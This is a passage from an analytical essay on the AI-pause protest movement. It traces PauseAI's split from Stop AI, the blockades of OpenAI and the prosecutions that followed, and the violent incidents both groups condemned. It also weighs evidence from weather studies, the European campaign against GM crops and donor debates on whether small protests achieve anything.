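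Lawbreaking would also have kept some people from taking part. Someone with a visa, a professional licence or small children can hold a sign for an hour but may not be able to risk a night in jail. PauseAI US was also lobbying politicians, who would probably have been less willing to meet an organisation whose members were awaiting trial. Employees who had doubts about their work might have listened to protesters on the pavement but resented being stopped from getting to their desks.

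In its early organisers' guide, PauseAI told readers that protests do not backfire unless they are violent. If that is right, a peaceful sit-in would not backfire either, and the leaders' refusal has to rest on their other reasons.

A third possibility is that PauseAI was right to stay lawful and still gained from the existence of a more disruptive group. Scholars of social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a group that goes further can make the moderates' demands seem reasonable. A commenter on PauseAI's 2026 break with its American namesake thought most of those scholars accepted the effect, but did not think highly of the field's methods. The moderates can benefit only if the public can tell the groups apart.

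### How Stop AI began

The two sides largely agree about why they separated. PauseAI US says its leaders would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, so the two founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he came to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting Kirchner through PauseAI, and that the two bonded over the direct action that PauseAI ruled out. This matches Elmore's account, except that she describes an expulsion rather than a new alliance.

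In the 2025 interview, however, Reichstadter said that Stop AI was founded on the aim of a permanent ban instead of a pause. Kirchner already wanted a permanent ban in February 2024, and he and Elmore still protested together. Tactics therefore explain the split better, though someone who wants a permanent ban may also have less patience with a campaign for a pause.

Stop AI's demands go much further than PauseAI's. It wants governments to destroy every existing model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which PauseAI would halt new training. It would then lower the limit for neural networks to 10¹² operations, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds. It also wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

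### A gate on Florida Street

Stop AI announced that it would blockade the gate of OpenAI's office at 575 Florida Street at noon on 21 October 2024. Remmelt (2024), one of the organisers, set out the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Members would sit in front of the gate until the police arrested them, and return after each release until a court held them in custody. They would then go to trial and plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

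The organisers hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to go on blocking AI companies' doors. A commenter called Jason, a former appeals court clerk, said it probably would not, because a trial court's verdict does not generally bind other courts. The prosecution cannot appeal against an acquittal, so the case was unlikely to produce a binding ruling. The police could still remove the protesters, and OpenAI could sue them for damages. Jason also expected the police to release most of them without a trial. Remmelt replied that the police were already doing so, and admitted not having thought about a civil lawsuit.

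The announcement claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Remmelt hoped only to be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention. That aim was more realistic, because a company can let staff in by another door or have them work from home.

Readers objected more strongly to the claim that AGI had a more than 99% probability of causing human extinction. Remmelt based this partly on the lack of proof that AGI would stay safe forever, as Kirchner later did, but a lack of proof shows only that the risk is not zero. Remmelt also argued that over a long enough time the system's failures would add up to a lethal one. That argument needs evidence about how often failures would happen and whether people could correct them. One commenter warned that readers would remember only the 99%, discover that few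 experts believed it and dismiss the group as cranks. Another, replying to the LessWrong copy of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, expressed respect for the protesters but said the figure would force even their natural supporters in PauseAI to disagree with them publicly.

Stop AI says it blocked OpenAI's front door several times. The best-documented blockade took place on a Saturday in February 2025, during a protest demanding that OpenAI shut down. The group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting at the doors. Police arrested three people for trespassing after they allegedly refused to leave OpenAI's property, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Transformer reported that Reichstadter was one of them.

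The prosecutions brought the group more attention than the sit-ins had. In November 2025 a man from the public defender's office climbed onto a San Francisco stage and served Altman with a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial. Stop AI said a jury of ordinary people would now consider whether AI might cause extinction, which was the aim of the necessity defence. In early December, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. By then he was no longer in Stop AI. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while the group says it removed him.

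Stop AI members also broke PauseAI's rule against verbal aggression. In February 2025, one jumped onto the stage at an Effective Altruism Global conference and called the speaker, who chairs the trust that helps govern Anthropic, a murderer.

### The lockdown and the attack on Altman's home

Stop AI had promised in its proposal that it would never turn violent and would condemn anyone who did. In November 2025 it expelled Kirchner over an alleged assault on Matthew Hall, its newly elected leader. Hall said that Kirchner hit him several times after he refused to hand over the group's money, and told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". When members found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty on 21 November, they warned the police and the AI companies, though they said they knew of no specific threat. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, and to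 remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. Kirchner was still missing the following spring.

WIRED mentioned Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI together as groups that had protested outside AI companies, so readers could easily have taken them for one movement. PauseAI US responded with the statement that describes its sign checks and pavement volunteer, and it acknowledged the protest it had organised with Kirchner in February 2024. It said that it was different and could point to specific rules to support this.

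On 10 April 2026, someone attacked Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. But he had used both groups' online forums. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years, attended no events and held no role. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

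The denials are reasonable if membership means taking part in a group's work. But anyone can join PauseAI's server, and Politico measured the group's membership in 2023 by counting the people on it. An open server helps a young movement recruit, but it also lets in people who haven't signed anything or met an organiser.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Sign checks cannot fully address this objection, because a placard without any blood on it can still say that everyone is going to die. PauseAI replied that frightened people look for something to do, and that without a peaceful movement some would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, also thought that organised protest gave people an alternative to violence. Both effects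 could be real, and one attack is not enough to tell which is stronger. PauseAI could soften its warnings to frighten fewer people, but it would then have to understate the danger it believes exists.

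## Judging what a small protest achieved

None of PauseAI's protests in 2023 and 2024 achieved a pause. The frontier labs kept training larger models, and no treaty followed. The organisers also had more modest aims, which were to get press attention, gain recruits and shift the Overton window. PauseAI US expected most of its good effects to come from that shift.

### Press, recruits and the Overton window

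Press attention is the easiest aim to check, because a report about a protest would not exist without the protest. A reasonable test is whether reporters from outside the neighbourhood covered it and whether their readers learned why the protesters were there. PauseAI kept a list of its coverage that included TIME, WIRED, Politico, Euronews, The Verge and Fortune. The list makes coverage of the protests look a little better than it was, since Meindertsma co-wrote the TIME article and several other entries are podcast interviews. Still, PauseAI reached international outlets within weeks, even though its protests in 2023 seldom drew as many as ten people.

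The protests got the best coverage when they coincided with something already in the news, such as Altman's speaking tour, OpenAI's work for the Pentagon or the Seoul summit. Timing probably mattered more than turnout, which is encouraging for a small group.

Recruitment would count as a success if strangers came, returned and started groups of their own. Before the October 2023 protests, the organisers told readers of *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* that money could not replace attendance, and promised "camaraderie and drinks afterward". The protests had spread to more countries by May 2024, which suggests that people were willing to start new groups. But crowds in any one place hardly grew, and most of the San Francisco protesters in October 2023 seem to have come from circles already worried about AI.

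The finances of PauseAI US also suggest strong support from few people. Its late 2024 appeal raised $100,000. Greg Colbourn gave a bitcoin, worth tens of thousands of dollars, and another supporter planned to give $30,000, so the two probably supplied most of the total. The group budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries but only $7,500 to $15,000 for events, so it could afford to keep protesting without a mass following.

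The protests' effect on the Overton window is much harder to measure. Polls are of limited use because many people liked the idea of a pause before PauseAI existed. YouGov found in April 2023 that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In July, after the first protests, the figure was 61%. Hardly any respondents could have seen a protest, so the fall is weak evidence of the protests' effect. The April figure suggests that PauseAI had less need to build public support for a pause than to get politicians to act on it.

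A better test is whether politicians took up measures they would previously have avoided. California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was the kind of moderate measure the theory predicts. PauseAI US held workshops where volunteers wrote to and called state legislators during the hearings. The legislature passed the bill, but the Center for AI Safety had drafted the original version and other groups also supported it. Its passage is consistent with a shift in the Overton window but doesn't show that the protests outside OpenAI caused one.

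### Did the protests bring about the British summit?

PauseAI came closest to claiming a political victory on its page about the Seoul summit, where it wrote that its primary goal had been to convince one government to organise a summit, and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". PauseAI didn't say there that the protest caused the announcement, but many readers would infer that it did.

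The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is dated 7 June, 19 days after the DeepMind picket of 19 May and 15 days after the Brussels protest that PauseAI sometimes calls its first. The claimed interval of five weeks is wrong because it would require a protest on 3 May, earlier than any on PauseAI's own list. Whoever made the claim may have counted from the group's founding.

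A gap of two or three weeks makes influence less likely than a gap of five. In under three weeks, officials would have had to notice a two-person stall, persuade the prime minister and arrange the announcement around a meeting with President Biden. The UK government gave as background the prime minister's discussion of AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima in May and his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street the same month. The announcement also mentioned the experts' warning of the week before but not the protesters, although governments seldom credit protesters even when they have listened to them.

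The protest locations don't fit well either. In Brussels, PauseAI had asked governments, "and the EU, specifically", to organise a summit. Its supporters demanded one in Parliament Square only after Britain had already announced one.

Even if the dates and places had matched, the order of events would not have shown that the protests led to the summit. GPT-4 and the open letter alarmed both the people who joined PauseAI and the people who advised ministers, so the protests and the summit could have had the same cause. PauseAI also had several demands, including a moratorium and a treaty, and a group with many demands will sometimes see one met by chance. An official's recollection or a memo mentioning the protests would be much better evidence, but none seems to have become public.

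### Evidence from much larger protests

Researchers can use rain to separate a protest's effects from those of the public mood that produced it. Fewer people attend when it rains, and unexpected rain is unrelated to local politics. If places where it rained on the day of a nationwide protest later vote differently from places that stayed dry, the protest is a likely reason.

Dickens (2025), in *Do protests work?*, reviewed five studies that used rain or similar weather shocks to estimate the effects of protests. Rain during the 2009 Tea Party protests lowered the Republican vote by about one percentage point at a later election. Rain on the first Earth Day, in 1970, predicted more birth defects a decade later, presumably because weaker demonstrations led to weaker pollution controls. Rain on the surrounding days did not. In a study of the Black Lives Matter protests, however, rain a month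 before they began predicted votes almost as well as rain during them, so Dickens left that study out of his combined estimate. He was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts.

He had given money to PauseAI US and admitted that he would prefer to find that protests work. But he also tested how fragile the result was by adding hypothetical unpublished studies that had found no effect. The estimated gain in vote share fell by half, and the evidence became borderline.

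The larger difficulty is that the protests studied were all big, nationwide and American. Dickens pointed out that demands with so much support cannot have been far outside the Overton window. PauseAI's crowds were tiny, and its leaders wanted to move the window because they thought their demand lay outside it. The studies also mostly measured votes, and someone who walked past a picket at OpenAI in 2024 had no obvious pause candidate to vote for. The research makes it more plausible that PauseAI could achieve something if it grew, but provides very little evidence about what a protest by a dozen people achieves.

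### The campaign against modified crops

The European campaign against genetically modified crops in the 1990s is a closer match in size to PauseAI's protests. Small groups of activists got wide media coverage with protests such as taking over Monsanto's headquarters in superhero costumes and appearing naked at the World Food Summit. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Major supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their products, and in 1999 European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops.

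The case shows that a campaign can win without huge crowds, even against a profitable technology backed by powerful companies, and before that technology has caused a disaster. The timing matters to PauseAI, whose supporters fear that humanity might not recover from the first real AI disaster.

People remember the European campaign against genetically modified food because it won, so its success is not evidence that small protests usually work. Other factors also contributed. Mad cow disease had frightened shoppers about food in general, the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made genetic technology seem unnatural, and Green parties that shared the campaigners' aims were in several governments. PauseAI had no such allies in power in 2023 or 2024.

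The campaigners also had ways to apply pressure that PauseAI lacked. Friends of the Earth could ask shoppers to avoid a supermarket until it changed its products. A boycott of AI is harder to organise because the technology is spread across many products and much of it is free. OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022 while developing ChatGPT, so its investors were not relying on that year's sales. Individual European countries could ban a crop without worrying that a rival would gain a military advantage by growing it.

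Scientists now broadly agree that genetically modified crops are safe to eat, so the success of the campaign against them is not evidence that the campaigners were right. A protest that successfully promotes a mistaken policy does harm, and PauseAI's critics and supporters disagree partly about whether the policy it promotes is mistaken.

### Critics and donors

Some of the sharpest criticism came from effective altruists, many of whom also worried about AI. In the November 2024 discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, Marcus Abramovitch accused the group of "juvenile stunts" that made other safety advocates look less serious, and said protesters had called Altman and Amodei evil. When Yanni Kyriacos asked for evidence, Abramovitch linked to a video of people chanting that OpenAI "sucks" and that Hassabis and Amodei were reckless. Søren Elverlin pointed out that nobody in the video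 called either man evil. Abramovitch conceded that he might have misremembered but thought he was "directionally correct".

Ben West considered "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" a tame chant by the standards of street protest, and he could imagine a successful movement using it. Whether it is juvenile depends partly on the audience. A passer-by would probably find it unremarkable, but an engineer at DeepMind might find it insulting and would learn nothing from it about what the company should do differently.

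Matrice Jacobine, who had likened an AI blockade to a climate protest in the mid-1800s, accused PauseAI of a "cargo cult approach" because it copied a movement that had a scientific consensus behind it. Elmore replied months later that acting as if an issue matters helps form such a consensus. She has a point about public agreement, but evidence rather than protest should persuade scientists. Jacobine also feared that alliances with artists and other opponents of AI would lead the group to campaign against image generators, which have little to do with extinction.

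A commenter called Tao argued that "fighting doesn't necessarily bring you closer to winning", and that a bad fight may be worse than none. Colbourn, the donor, answered that it was better to fight and lose than to "roll over and die". As Tao noted, this misses the point, because if a badly run protest makes a pause less likely, the danger of AI is a reason to avoid it. Tao was not confident that PauseAI's protests had this effect, but offered the argument as a reason to take criticism of its methods seriously.

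Samin judged PauseAI, especially PauseAI US, likely to do more harm than good. He cited the February 2024 protest about the Pentagon and said that PauseAI's website had once claimed AI would more likely than not let criminals hack everything and bring society down. He warned that security experts who read that would dismiss the rest of PauseAI's case. He said that PauseAI Global corrected the claim after he raised it, which suggests that the group could learn from critics.

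Samin was addressing Dickens, a donor who had compared 28 organisations and reached a different conclusion. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and had already given $5,000 to PauseAI Global. He had been sceptical of protests, suspecting that people protest mainly because they enjoy it. But he called pause protests "extremely neglected" and noted that institutional funders particularly disliked them, so a private donor's money could make more difference. The only organisation he ranked above PauseAI US was a small fund run by Samin.

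Neglect is a good reason to fund something that works at least a little, because the first few thousand dollars usually pay for the most useful activities. This reasoning doesn't apply to something harmful. Dickens and Samin agreed that few people were funding protests, but disagreed about how much harm protests might do.

One commenter on Dickens's post gave an example of that downside that applies directly to office protests. The commenter imagined executives deciding, at a critical moment, whether to devote 10% or 20% of their AI systems' work to alignment. If they associated safety with people who hated them, they might choose 10%. The commenter therefore wanted campaigners to weigh the goodwill they lost against any gain in the chance of a useful pause. Dickens doubted that goodwill was worth so much. He argued that companies would oppose any rules strong enough to prevent disaster,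 because such rules would cost them money, and that campaigners who avoided conflict with the companies would certainly fail to get those rules.

Both arguments depend on what executives would do in private, which outsiders can't observe. By late 2025, Dickens wrote in *Where I am donating in 2025* that he had become more confident that peaceful protests help because of his review of the weather studies. Those studies concern voters, though, and don't address the worry about executives.

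### Narrower demands and larger crowds in 2025 and 2026

PauseAI returned to Google DeepMind in London on 30 June 2025 with a demand the company could meet on its own. Google had promised at the Seoul summit to test its models rigorously and be open about who did the testing. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report, and the document it issued a month later did not mention outside evaluators. PauseAI asked Google to define when a model counts as deployed, set dates for its safety reports, and name the governments and independent experts who tested each model.

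Outsiders could check whether Google had done these things, whereas the request to OpenAI two years earlier had been too vague to check. PauseAI's ultimate goal was still a moratorium. It called the protest its biggest yet, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* later put attendance at a few dozen.

Individuals, not PauseAI, organised the hunger strikes of September 2025. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, began his outside Anthropic on 1 September. Days later Trazzi, the host of The Inside View, and Denys Sheremet began theirs outside DeepMind. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter requesting a meeting with Amodei and continued for 30 days, as Futurism reported. One person can hold a hunger strike, so the tactic suits a small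 movement, but hardly anyone can repeat it every month.

Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop if the other companies did too. This conditional pause became the main demand of the larger marches in 2026. It avoids the problem Tegmark described in 2023, because an executive can agree to it without giving rivals a lead.

PauseAI UK organised the London march of 28 February 2026 together with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI is already doing. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards. The march passed through King's Cross, where Joseph Miller, by then the director of PauseAI UK, had helped run the stall with the brownies in 2023.

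Many of the London marchers were new to the cause. Transformer reported meeting illustrators who feared for their work and people worried about data centres' water use. The San Francisco protest of October 2023 had not attracted this kind of newcomer, but their arrival also created the broad coalition that Jacobine had warned about. An illustrator who is mainly upset that AI copies her drawings may not care whether the next model is more powerful.

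Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, rather than PauseAI, organised the San Francisco marches of 2026, although PauseAI members joined the one on 21 March. Futurism reported nearly 200 people that day, while Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported "hundreds" at the second march, which went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. That could be anything from slightly more people than in March to several times as many.

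The march's specific demand attracted at least one participant. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general but admired the request for every chief executive to promise a conditional pause. The effective altruists' forum, where critics had called PauseAI juvenile, also carried a post titled *You should come to the AI protest*.

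Stop The AI Race also claimed influence when it advertised the July march. It said that Hassabis had told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, and that this had been the protesters' main request at DeepMind the previous September. The link is more plausible than the one between PauseAI and the British summit, because the protesters had made this specific request to his company. But Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction in 2023 and may have held the same view all along. Unless he says what changed his mind, if anything did, his position can't be credited to the hunger strikers.

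Turnout did not grow steadily after July. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen protesters at the technology conference on 17 September. Yet two days earlier, *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) had reported that Amodei, the head of a frontier lab, now endorsed slowing the AI race, which moved him closer to the protesters' position.
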